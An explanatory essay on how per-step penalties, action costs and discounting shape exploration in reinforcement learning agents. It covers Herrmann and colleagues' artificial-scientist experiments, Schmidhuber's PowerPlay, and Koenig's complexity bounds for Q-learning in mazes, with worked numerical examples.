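# How Small Costs per Step Change What an Agent Explores

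## How a cost per step changes what an agent tries

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect reward. At each time step, the agent takes an action, and its environment (a game, a maze, a laboratory bench) returns an observation and a number, the reward. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a single game, and the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

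Designers often discount later rewards when they add up the return. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1.

An agent that knows little about its environment has to explore by taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict, temporarily giving up the reward it could earn by repeating what already works. A trial, or experiment, is one attempt to learn something, and it lasts until the agent stops it. Most trials consist of interactions, which are steps that act on the environment and return an observation. But an agent can also work something out internally, for instance by running a simulation in its own model of the world. A trial that consists only of such computation is a thought experiment.

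A designer can choose whether to penalise exploration. A step penalty is a fixed small negative reward for every time step, whatever the agent does. An action cost is a negative reward for certain actions only, such as applying force, making a wrong move or calling a tool. Some systems use both. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) describes an agent that searches for proofs with Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols. The agent's reward falls by 1 for every proof step, so that endless loops accumulate large losses. It falls further for steps that leave the agent with more options to sort through, take Tamarin a long time to compute, or succeed only after a timeout and a second attempt.

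### The net value of a trial

Whether a charge of this kind matters depends on what the trial brings in. If a trial has expected gain G, takes n steps and includes m physical actions, then with a step penalty c and an action cost k per physical action its net value is

net value = G − c·n − k·m

The gain G is in the same units as the reward. It can include reward the agent finds during the trial and an exploration bonus, which is extra reward that some designers give for reaching something new or learning something.

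An agent can choose one of three trials or do nothing, which has a net value of 0. A thought experiment takes 5 steps and gains 0.3, a short physical trial takes 10 steps and gains 1, and a long physical trial takes 60 steps and gains 3. Both physical trials act on the world at every step, so m equals n for them, while m is 0 for the thought experiment.

| Step penalty c | Action cost k | Thought experiment | Short trial | Long trial | Best choice |
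|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | long |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | long |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 | short |
| 0.12 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −4.2 | nothing |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 1.2 | long |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.4 | −0.6 | short |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.1 | −2.4 | thought experiment |

With no action cost, the agent switches from the long trial to the short one at c = 0.04. The long trial gains 2 more than the short one but takes 50 more steps. That is a gain of 0.04 per extra step, so the extra steps aren't worth taking when c is higher. At c = 0.1 the agent stops experimenting, because the short trial gains 0.1 per step and no other option gains more per step. The thought experiment is never the best option here because, although it is quick, its steps cost as much as those of the trials and gain less.

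Raising the action cost k while holding the step penalty c at 0.01 changes the agent's choice. At k = 0.03 the agent switches from the long trial to the short one. At k = 0.065 it switches to the thought experiment, which still nets 0.25 because it has no action cost, so the agent replaces interaction with internal computation. A step penalty alone could not have caused this switch in this example because it applies to thinking and acting at the same rate.

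All of this depends on G, the agent's estimate, which can be wrong. The formula also has no term for how well a trial represents the world, so a misleading low-cost trial can score as well as an informative one.

### When to stop

An agent can often decide during a trial whether to continue, based on what it has found so far. The net-value formula then becomes a stopping rule, under which the agent continues while the next step's expected gain exceeds its cost. Suppose the first step of a trial gains 0.5 and each later step gains half as much as the one before, with c = 0.1 and no action cost. The third step is worth taking because it gains 0.125, but the fourth is not, because it gains only 0.0625. The net value is 0.575 after three steps, compared with 0.55 after two and about 0.54 after four.

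*Alert* (2025) applies this kind of trade-off to early classification, where a program receives measurements one at a time and must decide when to commit to a label. Waiting brings better evidence but raises a delay cost. The designer can charge the whole delay cost when the program commits, or charge each increase as it happens. Without discounting, the totals are equal because the increases add up to the final delay cost. If a wrong label costs 1 and one more measurement would cut the chance of a wrong label from 30 to 20 percent, waiting is worth 0.1, so the program should wait if the delay cost will rise by less than that.

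The one-step version of the rule fails when gains arrive late. Suppose the short trial from the table yields nothing for nine steps and its whole gain of 1 on the tenth. At c = 0.05, the first step costs 0.05 and gains nothing, so an agent that looks only one step ahead never begins, although the complete trial would net 0.5. The agent should instead continue if the expected further gain exceeds the expected further cost for at least one later stopping point.

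When deciding whether to continue, the agent should consider only the costs still to come. After six steps of that trial, it has incurred a cost of 0.3 that it cannot recover, and the remaining four steps will cost 0.2. It should finish if it still expects the gain of 1. If it learns at that point that the chance of any gain has dropped to 15 percent, the expected gain is 0.15, which is less than the remaining cost, so it should quit. Being able to quit early also makes risky trials more attractive at the start, because the agent is not committed to all ten steps.

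How far ahead the agent looks matters as much as the size of the penalty, because even a small penalty can rule out every trial that starts slowly if the agent's horizon is short.

### When a uniform penalty cancels

So far each trial has paid for its own steps. Now give the agent a fixed lifetime of 60 steps, charge it c for every one of them including idle ones, and count everything together. The agent can spend its life on the long trial, for 3 − 60c. Or it can run the short trial once and then sit idle for 50 steps, for 1 − 60c. The long trial wins by 2 at any value of c, and the switch at 0.04 has disappeared. (If the agent had six different short trials available, each worth 1, it would do better to run them all, for 6 − 60c. But that is because its time is scarce, and it would make the same choice with no penalty.)

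*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the general argument. Adding a constant to every reward changes the return of a course of action by that constant times its length. If all courses of action from a given state have the same length, their returns change by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The ranking also stays the same in tasks that never end, because with a discount factor γ, a penalty of c per step adds up to c/(1 − γ) for every policy.

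When episodes can end at different times, adding a constant to the reward for every step can change the best policy, sometimes drastically. Knox and colleagues use a small grid world in which the agent receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to go straight there. If 2 is added to each reward, the agent receives +1 per step, and the best policy is to stay away from the goal forever.

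A uniform penalty per step changes the best policy only if the agent can do something to stop the penalty, such as ending the episode. Ending a trial also works if the designer scores each trial separately, because the trial's length then affects its score even though the agent keeps running afterwards. Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) scored trials this way in *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments*, where they built an artificial scientist that designs its own experiments.

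When failure ends the episode, a time penalty encourages the agent to fail quickly, as *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) points out. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1, and a half-trained agent reaches it in 30 percent of its attempts, each lasting 50 steps. With a penalty of c per step, the average return from trying is 0.3 − 50c. If the agent can instead walk off a ledge immediately and end the episode with no further penalty, the ledge is the better option once c exceeds 0.006. A more skilful agent would keep trying at a higher penalty, but this one may never become more skilful because it has stopped trying. The paper also objects that a uniform penalty treats productive and unproductive steps alike. In its maze experiment, where robots learned from demonstrators who could not move freely, penalties of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 all failed to match the efficiency of a method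 that picked out the useful parts of a demonstration.

Action costs do not cancel in this way, because an agent can avoid them by idling. If an action cost of k per step replaces the step penalty in the 60-step lifetime above, the long trial is worth 3 − 60k and the short trial followed by idling is worth 1 − 10k. The agent therefore again switches to the short trial when k exceeds 0.04.

### Penalty and discounting

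Discounting also favours quick results, but it works differently from a step penalty. A step penalty subtracts c·n from the reward for a trial of n steps, however large that reward is, while discounting multiplies a gain that arrives after n steps by γ^n.

*IterResearch* (2025) trains agents to answer research questions over many rounds of searching. It pushes them toward shorter research through discounting alone, with no explicit length penalty. With a discount factor of γ = 0.995, the third step of a run that reaches the right answer in 5 steps earns 7.8 percent more reward than the third step of a run that needs 20.

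Suppose the agent discounts the gains from the three trials in the table, each gain arrives at the end of its trial, and there is no other penalty. The agent then prefers the short trial to the long one once γ falls below about 0.978, and chooses the thought experiment once γ falls below about 0.786. With a step penalty, the sequence was different: the agent skipped the thought experiment and eventually chose no trial at all. Probably the most important difference for exploration is that discounting alone never makes the agent stop trying, because a positive gain stays positive however much the agent discounts it.

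Step penalties and discount factors also respond differently to scale. If all three gains are multiplied by ten, the critical step penalty rises from 0.04 to 0.4, while the critical discount factor stays at 0.978. A designer who sets a penalty therefore has to know roughly how large the gains are, which is hard when the agent is still learning what its rewards will be. In a lifetime of fixed length, however, the total penalty is the same whatever the agent does and whenever the gain arrives, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. Discounting still can. In the 60-step lifetime, an agent with γ = 0.97 picks the short trial and then idles, even with no step penalty.

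Discounting and a step penalty have opposite effects on whether an agent should delay a loss. Suppose an agent faces an unavoidable loss of 1. With γ = 0.99, delaying it by 100 steps reduces it to about 0.37, so the agent benefits from waiting. With a step penalty of 0.01 and no discounting, the same delay increases the total loss from 1 to 2.

Something similar to the first case happens when language models are trained on mathematics problems. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that responses tend to grow longer when the problems are so hard that most rewards are negative, and shorter when the model solves the problems at least occasionally. Its explanation is that longer outputs are more likely to reduce the training loss when rewards are mostly negative, which is not quite the mechanism in the example. Still, the length of the agent's deliberation changed without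 any penalty on length.

### Why a step penalty is not neutral shaping

Reward shaping means adding rewards to a task to guide learning. However, the agent may learn to collect the added rewards and neglect the task. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 with extra reward for progress toward a goal. The agent rode in circles, collecting the extra reward repeatedly, instead of going to the goal.

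Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to rule this out. Their method starts from a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state of the environment. On each move from a state s to a state s′ the agent receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When the agent leaves a state, it in effect loses the reward it received for entering it. Over an episode of T steps the intermediate terms cancel, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the new return as the old return plus γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), where s_0 is the first state and s_T the last. The agent's policy doesn't affect s_0, and in a task without end γ^T·Φ(s_T) goes to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential Φ is bounded. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same constant, so the best policy stays the best.

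When episodes end, shaping may still change the best policy, because the last state's potential remains in the total reward and can differ from one ending to another. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) gives the standard remedy, which is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero.

The theorem also has a converse, which Bahrpeyma restates as saying that potential-based shaping is the only form of added reward, apart from harmless rescaling, that preserves the best policies in every environment. Other forms may be safe in a particular environment, but showing this requires knowing something about that environment.

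A step penalty can distinguish between routes that potential-based shaping rewards equally. In a maze with no discounting, if the potential Φ is minus the distance to the exit, each move toward the exit earns 1 and each move away loses 1. Starting 10 squares from the exit, a direct route of 10 moves earns a total of 10, and so does a wandering route of 30 moves, 20 toward the exit and 10 away from it. Under a step penalty of 0.01, the direct route loses 0.1 and the wandering route loses 0.3. No potential can reproduce that difference, because an undiscounted potential term adds up to zero around any closed loop, while a step penalty reduces the reward for every move in the loop.

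Suppose the maze has two exits, one worth 1 at a distance of 10 moves and one worth 3 at a distance of 60. The far exit is best, and it stays best under potential-based shaping if the potential is zero at both exits, whatever the potential is elsewhere. A step penalty above 0.04 makes the near exit best, which changes the task. The designer may have intended that change if finishing sooner matters.

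With discounting, a step penalty of c counts as potential-based shaping only in a task that never ends. If every state has the same potential, c/(1 − γ), the shaping term is exactly −c on every move. The penalties then add up to the same total whatever the agent does, so the best policy doesn't change, as the theorem requires. In a task that can end, the terminal state must have a potential of zero, so the last move would carry a penalty of c/(1 − γ), equal to the discounted penalties for continuing forever. With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that penalty is 1. An ordinary step penalty subtracts only 0.01 for the last move and nothing afterwards, so the agent loses less reward by finishing early.

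An agent can learn faster with one reward function than with another, even when both have the same best policy. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) sampled about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava. About 5,000 of them made the intended policy the best one, and a standard learning algorithm learned it much faster with some of these than with others. The usual rewards for this grid are −0.04 per step, +1 for the goal and −1 for the lava. Changing them to −0.0223, +0.6119 and −1 raised the number of correct choices in 100,000 steps from 83,666 to 88,364.

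The effect on learning can be far larger than that. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes a task called MysteryPath, in which agents had to find and follow a path and received a small penalty for each step off it. The penalty did not change the best policy, because a perfect agent never leaves the path. Yet every type of agent ended with a success rate of zero. They stayed on squares they had already found to be safe until the episode ended after 128 steps. In terms of the net-value formula, an agent that has not yet found the goal has little reason to expect a gain from looking for it, while a wrong step brings a certain penalty and standing still brings no penalty.

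## An artificial scientist that pays for every time step

In December 2022, Herrmann and colleagues described an artificial scientist, a set of neural networks that invents experiments, predicts their outcomes, and learns from the predictions that fail. The paper gives a general design that includes a penalty for each time step, and tests parts of it in two small studies, one in a simulated environment and one with pure computation.

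### How a trial works

A neural network's weights are the numbers that determine how it computes outputs from inputs. In the general design, a network called the controller sets the weights of a second network, the experiment. The experiment is recurrent, so it carries an internal state from one step to the next and can run like a program. With enough memory, a recurrent network can compute anything an ordinary computer can. The controller can therefore, in principle, create an experiment to compute the answer to any yes-or-no question that a program could settle.

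A trial goes like this:

1. The controller switches on an output called START and writes out the experiment's weights.
2. Before the experiment runs, a third network, the model, reads those weights and outputs a probability that the answer will be yes.
3. The experiment runs. At each step it can take in observations and send out actions, and it also computes two extra outputs, HALT and RESULT.
4. When HALT rises above 0.5, the experiment stops. The answer is yes if RESULT is above 0.5 at that moment, and no otherwise.
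5. The model trains for a fixed time on all experiments so far, including the new one. The controller receives a curiosity reward that depends on how surprising the answer was.

An experiment might push a simulated vehicle north until it stops moving, then return yes if the vehicle is east of where it started. The model has to predict the answer from the weights and the history of earlier trials, much as a programmer might predict what code will return without running it.

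HALT is an output of the experiment, so the weights the controller writes also determine how long the trial lasts and how much step penalty it incurs. The same weights determine whether the trial acts on the environment or is a thought experiment.

### Prediction error and information gain

In 1990 Schmidhuber built an earlier system with a controller and a model. The model learned to predict how the environment would respond to the controller's actions, and the controller's reward was the model's prediction error. This works in many deterministic environments but can fail where outcomes are random. If a television shows white noise, the model's error stays high forever, so the controller may keep the agent in front of the screen.

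Later systems therefore rewarded improvement in the model's predictions. One measure of improvement is information gain, which compares the model's predictions before and after it learns from a trial. If the model gave a yes the probability p before training and P afterwards, then

information gain = P·ln(P/p) + (1 − P)·ln((1 − P)/(1 − p))

The usual measure of prediction error for a yes/no question is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual answer. The two measures can differ a lot, as three invented trials show:

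| Model's prediction | Answer | p | P | Prediction error | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| confident and wrong | no | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| unsure | no | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.005 |
| confident and right | yes | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Prediction error and information gain both reward the first trial most. But a coin flip, which the model can never learn to predict, keeps producing a prediction error of about 0.69, while its information gain is close to zero. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) describes a third reward, which is largest when a nearly certain yes/no prediction fails, and likens this to an experiment designed to contradict a firm prediction.

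Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) proved in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that the choice of reward can determine what an agent finds out. In their example, a machine has an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display, or keep the display, which shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. If the agent is rewarded for improbable observations, its best policy at every discount factor below 1 is to skip the inspection.

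Information gain works better if the designer sums it without discounting. Viteri and colleagues proved that the total is then always higher for a policy that collects strictly better evidence, provided there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent starts by giving each a nonzero probability. The guarantee no longer holds with a step penalty, because the policy that learns more may also take more steps.

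*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) also found, in simulations, that agents explored more thoroughly when rewarded for information gain than for novelty, a simpler reward that favours rarely visited states. But learning progress, the improvement in an agent's predictions, is harder to estimate than prediction error. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), by Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, notes that WorldLLM, a system that refines written hypotheses about its environment, did best when rewarded for prediction error and worse when rewarded for learning progress.

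Herrmann and colleagues used information gain in their general design and in the study of thought experiments. They used prediction error in the simulated environment, which has no randomness.

### Where the preference for cheap questions comes from

The preference for questions that can be answered quickly is older than this step penalty. Between 1997 and 2002 Schmidhuber developed a system in which two modules proposed computational experiments and bet on the outcomes. If their predictions differed, the system ran the experiment and the winner collected the loser's bet. The system subtracted no fixed amount per step, but, as Schmidhuber explained in *POWERPLAY* (2011), every computation and physical action took time and so lowered the reward per unit of time. A slow experiment therefore had to bring in more reward than a quick one to be equally attractive.

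PowerPlay, the framework that the 2011 paper introduced, searches for a new problem paired with a change to its current problem solver. A pair qualifies if the old solver fails on the new problem, the changed solver succeeds, and the changed solver can still do everything the old one could. PowerPlay accepts the first pair that qualifies and then starts again. The search favors the problem that takes the least time to invent, solve and check.

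*First Experiments with PowerPlay* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) implements this with time limits. In round m of the search, a candidate program of L bits may run for at most 2^(m−L) steps, so each additional bit halves the time. In round 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and an 8-bit program gets 4. The search usually reaches simple problems first because complicated ones don't get enough time until later rounds.

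A second version of PowerPlay charges for time explicitly. Schmidhuber's example of a cost function is

cost = size of the solver + α·Σ(t − r)

where the sum runs over all problems, t is the time needed to solve a problem, r is the reward for solving it, and α sets the weight of time against size. He recommends a reward for new problems that exceeds the longest time allowed. If that limit is 100 steps, the reward is 150 and α is 1, a new problem that takes 90 steps contributes −60 to the cost, and one that takes 20 steps contributes −130. Both are worth adding, and the quick one is worth more. This is the trade-off in the net-value formula, with a reward set high enough that time alone never rules out a new problem.

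Schmidhuber lists the search's greediness as one of its drawbacks, because easy problems may keep the system from learning to solve hard ones, at least for a while. He expected the easy problems to run out, since a solver that has learned a few tasks can often do many similar ones it has never tried. Srivastava and colleagues saw this kind of progression in a network that generated its own exercises in labelling points in a square. The first exercises needed only a straight boundary between the two labels, and later ones needed increasingly curved boundaries.

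### Experiments in a force field

In the first of the 2022 studies, an agent moves around a plane while a fixed field of forces pushes on it. The agent observes its position and velocity and acts by applying forces to itself. It receives a reward of −0.1 at every time step and +100 for coming very close to a goal. The step penalty is the same whether the agent pushes hard or drifts. The agent is never reset, so each experiment starts where the last one ended.

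Herrmann and colleagues simplified the general design here. The experiment is a small network without memory that turns the agent's current state into a force and a provisional result. Instead of a HALT output, the controller supplies a number that sets the expected runtime. Because the environment is differentiable, the training procedure can directly calculate how a small change in the controller's weights would affect the rewards of the resulting experiment.

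In training, an experiment's score is effectively the model's prediction error minus 0.1 for each step. The score formally includes the reward for reaching the goal, but that reward appears suddenly when the agent arrives, so it gives the training procedure no direction in which to adjust the weights. The controller therefore learns nothing about where the goal is, and the agent can only find it by chance during an experiment that is surprising for other reasons.

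Across 30 runs with different random seeds, the generated experiments reached the goal more often per interaction than purely random experiments did. Herrmann and colleagues measured this by dividing each arrival at the goal by the number of steps in that experiment and adding up the results, so an arrival counts for 0.1 in a 10-step experiment and 0.02 in a 50-step one. The generated experiments lasted 22.9 steps on average, compared with 50 for the random ones.

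To check whether shorter experiments have a built-in advantage, the appendix includes random experiments that average 20 steps. These did about as well as the longer random ones, so shortness alone doesn't explain the controller's success. More likely, the controller chose better experiments.

Herrmann and colleagues also removed the curiosity reward and kept the step penalty. The controller then failed to generate experiments that found the goal, which isn't surprising, because only the penalty was left to guide its training.

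Neither the main study nor the appendix includes the opposite run, with the curiosity reward but no step penalty. Without it, we can't tell whether the penalty helped the agent reach the goal or how much it shortened the experiments, since a controller with curiosity alone might have averaged 25 steps or 80. The difference between 22.9 and 50 steps doesn't answer this, because the random runtimes were drawn uniformly between 0 and 100 and so average 50 whatever the penalty is.

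### Why the experiments grew longer

As the study went on, the controller generated longer experiments, even though each additional step carried a penalty of 0.1. Herrmann and colleagues had predicted this. They argue that the short experiments became "boring", meaning no longer surprising, once the model learned to predict them. As evidence, they report that the model's predictions for newly generated experiments became more accurate. They compared this accuracy with the model's accuracy on randomly drawn experiments to separate changes in the controller's choices from general improvement in the model.

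Longer experiments can score higher despite the penalty once the model has learned to predict shorter ones. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per step, and at first a 10-step experiment has a prediction error of 1.5 and a 30-step experiment has one of 2.5. After the penalty, the short experiment scores 0.5 and the long one −0.5. When the model has learned to predict the short experiment, its error drops to 0.1 and its score to −0.9. The long one is as surprising as before and still scores −0.5, so the controller now does better with the long one.

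Both final scores are negative. An agent that was free to do nothing would have stopped experimenting at that point, but the controller in the force field had to supply a new experiment every time. The longer runtimes may therefore depend on this requirement. Under the paper's formula, a 22.9-step experiment incurs a penalty of 2.29, which is more than its prediction error unless the model gave the actual answer a probability of about 10 percent or less. Many of the generated experiments could therefore have scored below zero.

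The same problem would arise in any agent that combines a constant step penalty with a curiosity reward. Curiosity rewards fade as the agent learns, which Herrmann and colleagues consider an advantage because the external reward then dominates. But the step penalty is part of the external reward and doesn't fade, so unless the agent has found another source of reward by then, the penalty will eventually outweigh the reward from any experiment.

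Longer experiments are also not necessarily more instructive. In a force field, small prediction errors can build up from step to step, so a long experiment may be surprising only because it exceeds what the model can compute. Similarly, *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that when one language model invents problems for another and its reward depends only on how often the other solves them, it drifts toward artificially complex problems that are useless for learning. A step penalty would discourage long problems of this kind, but it would discourage long, useful problems just as much. In the force field, the generated experiments reached the goal more often than random ones, so they were not merely complicated.

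### Thought experiments without a penalty

The second study consists entirely of thought experiments. Each experiment is a recurrent network with no inputs. It runs from its starting state until its HALT output exceeds 0.5, then outputs yes or no. There is no environment and no step penalty. The controller receives a list of earlier experiments with their answers and rewards, and has to infer from them what might still be informative.

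The reward for a new experiment is the information gain averaged over all experiments in memory. It measures how much the model's predictions for the whole collection change once the new experiment is included in training. Over 20 runs with different random seeds, this reward rose briefly, if at all, and then declined steadily. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that part of the decline occurs because each new experiment has less influence on the model as the collection grows.

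The average runtime again increased over time, though only slightly. This partly supports the explanation from the force field, since experiments can evidently grow longer as short ones become predictable, with or without a penalty. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the model learns to predict short experiments more easily, so these bring more information gain at first and longer ones become more interesting later.

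But if that is right, it also weakens the case that the step penalty makes an agent begin with short experiments. A reward for learning can favour short experiments on its own, because they are easier to learn from. Also, a randomly initialised experiment in this study halted after about 1.6 steps on average. Since the minimum is one step, random changes to the weights have more room to lengthen an experiment than to shorten it, which could account for some of the small increase. The two studies also used different curiosity rewards and different kinds of network, so comparing them can't replace a run of the force field without the penalty.

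### The switch from acting to thinking

Herrmann and colleagues also argue that if physical actions cost much more than steps of internal computation, the controller has a reason to propose thought experiments, and most of its early experiments may be of this kind. The net-value formula gives the same switch to thought experiments when the action cost is high enough. The argument holds if the thought experiments are surprising enough to compete with physical ones, but nobody has shown that the controller would find such experiments.

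Neither study could test the claim, because the controller never has to choose between acting and thinking. Every experiment in the force field acts on the environment, while none in the second study can. The force field also has no extra penalty for physical actions. Herrmann and colleagues left combining the two setups to future work.

The nearest evidence comes from the 2012 PowerPlay experiments, in which Srivastava and colleagues let a recurrent network move a small window over a photograph of the city of Lugano. The network's tasks were to reach particular internal states, usually after looking at parts of the picture. In 8 hours on an ordinary PC, the system invented 67 new action sequences of up to 27 steps. Its other 273 accomplishments were all simplifications that reduced either the size of the network's weights or the number of connections used across all tasks.

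As these simplifications accumulated, the network needed fewer interactions for tasks it had already learned. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that it was building internal representations to replace looking. This happened without a separate penalty on actions, because the pressure was to reduce computation in general, including the computation used to move the window. However, the network was repeating old tasks more efficiently, not choosing a thought experiment as a new question. Because the photograph never changed, whatever the network had stored about it stayed correct.

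### What a thought experiment can teach

A thought experiment can reveal consequences of information an agent already has. In the second study, the weights of an experiment determine its answer, but the model doesn't know the answer until the experiment has run. Mathematicians similarly work out what follows from a set of axioms. An agent with an accurate map can discover a shortcut without taking a step. An agent can also discover a contradiction, for example if its map implies that a corridor is 10 metres long and its travel records imply 15. It then knows that something is wrong, but it may have to measure the corridor to find out which figure to correct.

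A thought experiment can't reveal an error shared by everything the agent uses to conduct it. Suppose the agent's internal simulation of the force field leaves out a strong current in one corner. In a simulated trip through that corner, the agent reaches the goal. The model's prediction may have been wrong, in which case the model can learn from the result and the controller is credited with an information gain. But on a real trip, the current would push the agent off course. More simulated trips would only make the model better at predicting the faulty simulation, while a single real trip could expose the mistake.

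High action costs are risky because the agent will rely most on its simulation where those costs are high, which is also where it has collected the least evidence about whether the simulation is right. The agent can't detect a wrong simulation from its curiosity reward, because information gain measures how much the model's predictions changed, not whether they became more accurate.

PowerPlay has a less obvious example of the same limit. To check that a changed solver still has an old skill, it can replay the recorded observations and see whether the solver responds with the same actions. Schmidhuber notes that this often uses fewer resources than a test in the environment. The replay shows whether the solver has lost the skill, but not whether a change in the environment has made the skill stop working. Schmidhuber handles this by defining the same goal in a changed environment as a different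 task.

Amayuelas and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, raise a related objection to several "curiosity" rewards for language models. Such a reward may, for instance, favour answers to which the model assigns a low probability. They grant that this can usefully broaden a search. But the reward depends only on the model's own output, so it carries no information about how the world responds to an action.

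### Later work

The closest successor among language-model systems is *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), which proposes hypotheses about a dataset and writes programs to test them. Before each test, it asks a language model many times whether the hypothesis is true, and it asks again after showing the model the results. It estimates the model's belief before and after the test from the share of "true" answers. A result counts as a surprise only if the average belief crosses 50 percent.

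On 21 real datasets, AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29 percent more such surprises than other search methods with the same budget. In a study with human judges, about two thirds of its surprises also surprised people with scientific training. But the budget was 500 hypotheses, not a number of time steps. A hypothesis that needed a long analysis counted the same as one that needed a single line of code, so the budget did not favor short experiments. Agarwal and colleagues could set the budget this way because running a test on existing data takes few resources.

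Few researchers have worked on inventing experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes this from selecting among experiments that humans have already defined, as many automated laboratories do when they choose temperatures or concentrations within a fixed range. Amayuelas and colleagues list five conditions for open-ended curiosity. The agent must predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions during the task, choose actions for what it is likely to learn from them, retain what it learns, and decide for itself what to investigate. They found no system that fully meets all five. Herrmann's own research has moved toward measuring computation inside language models, judging by the 2025 and 2026 titles in *Herrmann, Vincent*, ML Anthology's list of his publications.

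*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) proposes an environment that comes closer to the missing test of action costs. Every action uses energy from a limited store, and an agent with little energy left can move only more weakly or less predictably. The aim is to find out which curiosity rewards lead agents to keep their energy stable. To test the claim about thought experiments, a designer would also have to let the agents compute without moving, using less energy than they would by moving, and count how often they did so.

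## Maze learners that lose a point for every move

The force-field study did not show whether its step penalty improved the search. A penalty provably helps a simpler learner in a simpler world. A learner searching for the exit of an unknown maze can need a number of moves that grows exponentially with the size of the maze if it receives a reward only at the exit. If it loses a point for every move instead, the number grows no faster than the cube of the number of squares.

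Earlier researchers had concluded that a learner without prior knowledge needed extra mechanisms to avoid the exponential search. In *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Koenig and Simmons proved that changing the rewards or the learner's starting values was enough. They developed the result further in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996).

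### Q-learning

The proof concerns Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The learner keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every action a in every state s. The number estimates the return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. In the simplest version, the learner always takes the action with the highest number in its current state. If the action brings a reward r and leads to state s′, the learner replaces the old number:

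Q(s, a) ← r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and it is 0 if s′ is the goal, because the episode ends there. The learner can replace the old number completely when an action always has the same result. If results vary, it instead moves the number a fraction of the way toward the new value. This fraction is called the learning rate.

This learner has no map, so it can't predict where an action leads. It compares only the numbers for its current square.

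### A corridor worked by hand

Suppose the goal is N moves from the start of a corridor. On every square, one action moves the learner forward one square and the other returns it to the start. The learner doesn't know which is which until it tries them.

With a reward only at the goal and a table full of zeros, every update before the goal gives 0 + γ·0 = 0. The table stays blank, so the learner has to choose at random. (If it settled ties by a fixed rule, it could go round in a loop forever.) Let E_k be the average number of moves it takes to reach square k. From there it makes one more move, which half the time sends it back to the start, so

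E_(k+1) = E_k + 1 + ½·E_(k+1), which gives E_(k+1) = 2·E_k + 2

With E_0 = 0, the averages for corridors of 1, 2 and 3 moves are 2, 6 and 14, and the average for N moves is 2^(N+1) − 2. A corridor 10 moves long takes 2,046 moves on average, and one 20 moves long takes about 2.1 million.

Now charge 1 point per move, without discounting, and let the learner be unlucky enough to pick "return" at every tie. For N = 3 the search goes like this:

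| Move | Square | Value of "advance" | Value of "return" | Choice | New value of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | return | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | advance | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | return | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | return | −2 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | −2 | advance | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | −2 | advance | −1 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | return | −2 |
| 8 | 0 | −1 | −2 | advance | −2 |
| 9 | 1 | −1 | −2 | advance | −1 |
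| 10 | 2 | 0 | −2 | advance (goal) | −1 |

An action the learner has tried has a negative value, while an untried one still has 0, so the learner always takes an untried action if the square has one. Otherwise, it takes the action that seems to lead to the goal soonest, based on values that are still best-case guesses. With the same bad luck in a corridor of 10 moves, it reaches the goal after 90 moves.

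A learner that only counts its past choices can explore very slowly. Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, analysed a learner that always takes the action it has taken least often on the current square. Claude Shannon used this method in the late 1940s for an electronic mouse that searched a maze. In a corridor of n squares whose first square has only one exit, the method can need 3·2^(n−2) − 2 moves, which is exactly the average for random choice. For 11 squares that is 1,534 moves. The penalised learner avoids this because each update also uses the best value on the next square. If a square leads nowhere new, its values fall, and then the values of the actions that lead to it fall too.

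### How bad the worst maze is

Koenig's bound on the number of moves Q-learning takes to reach the goal in a maze of n squares is O(n³), meaning at most some constant times n³. It holds when the starting values are zero, each move carries a penalty of 1, every action has a fixed result, no two actions on a square lead to the same place, and the learner can reach the goal from every square. The bound is tight because in some mazes the number of moves needed grows as n³.

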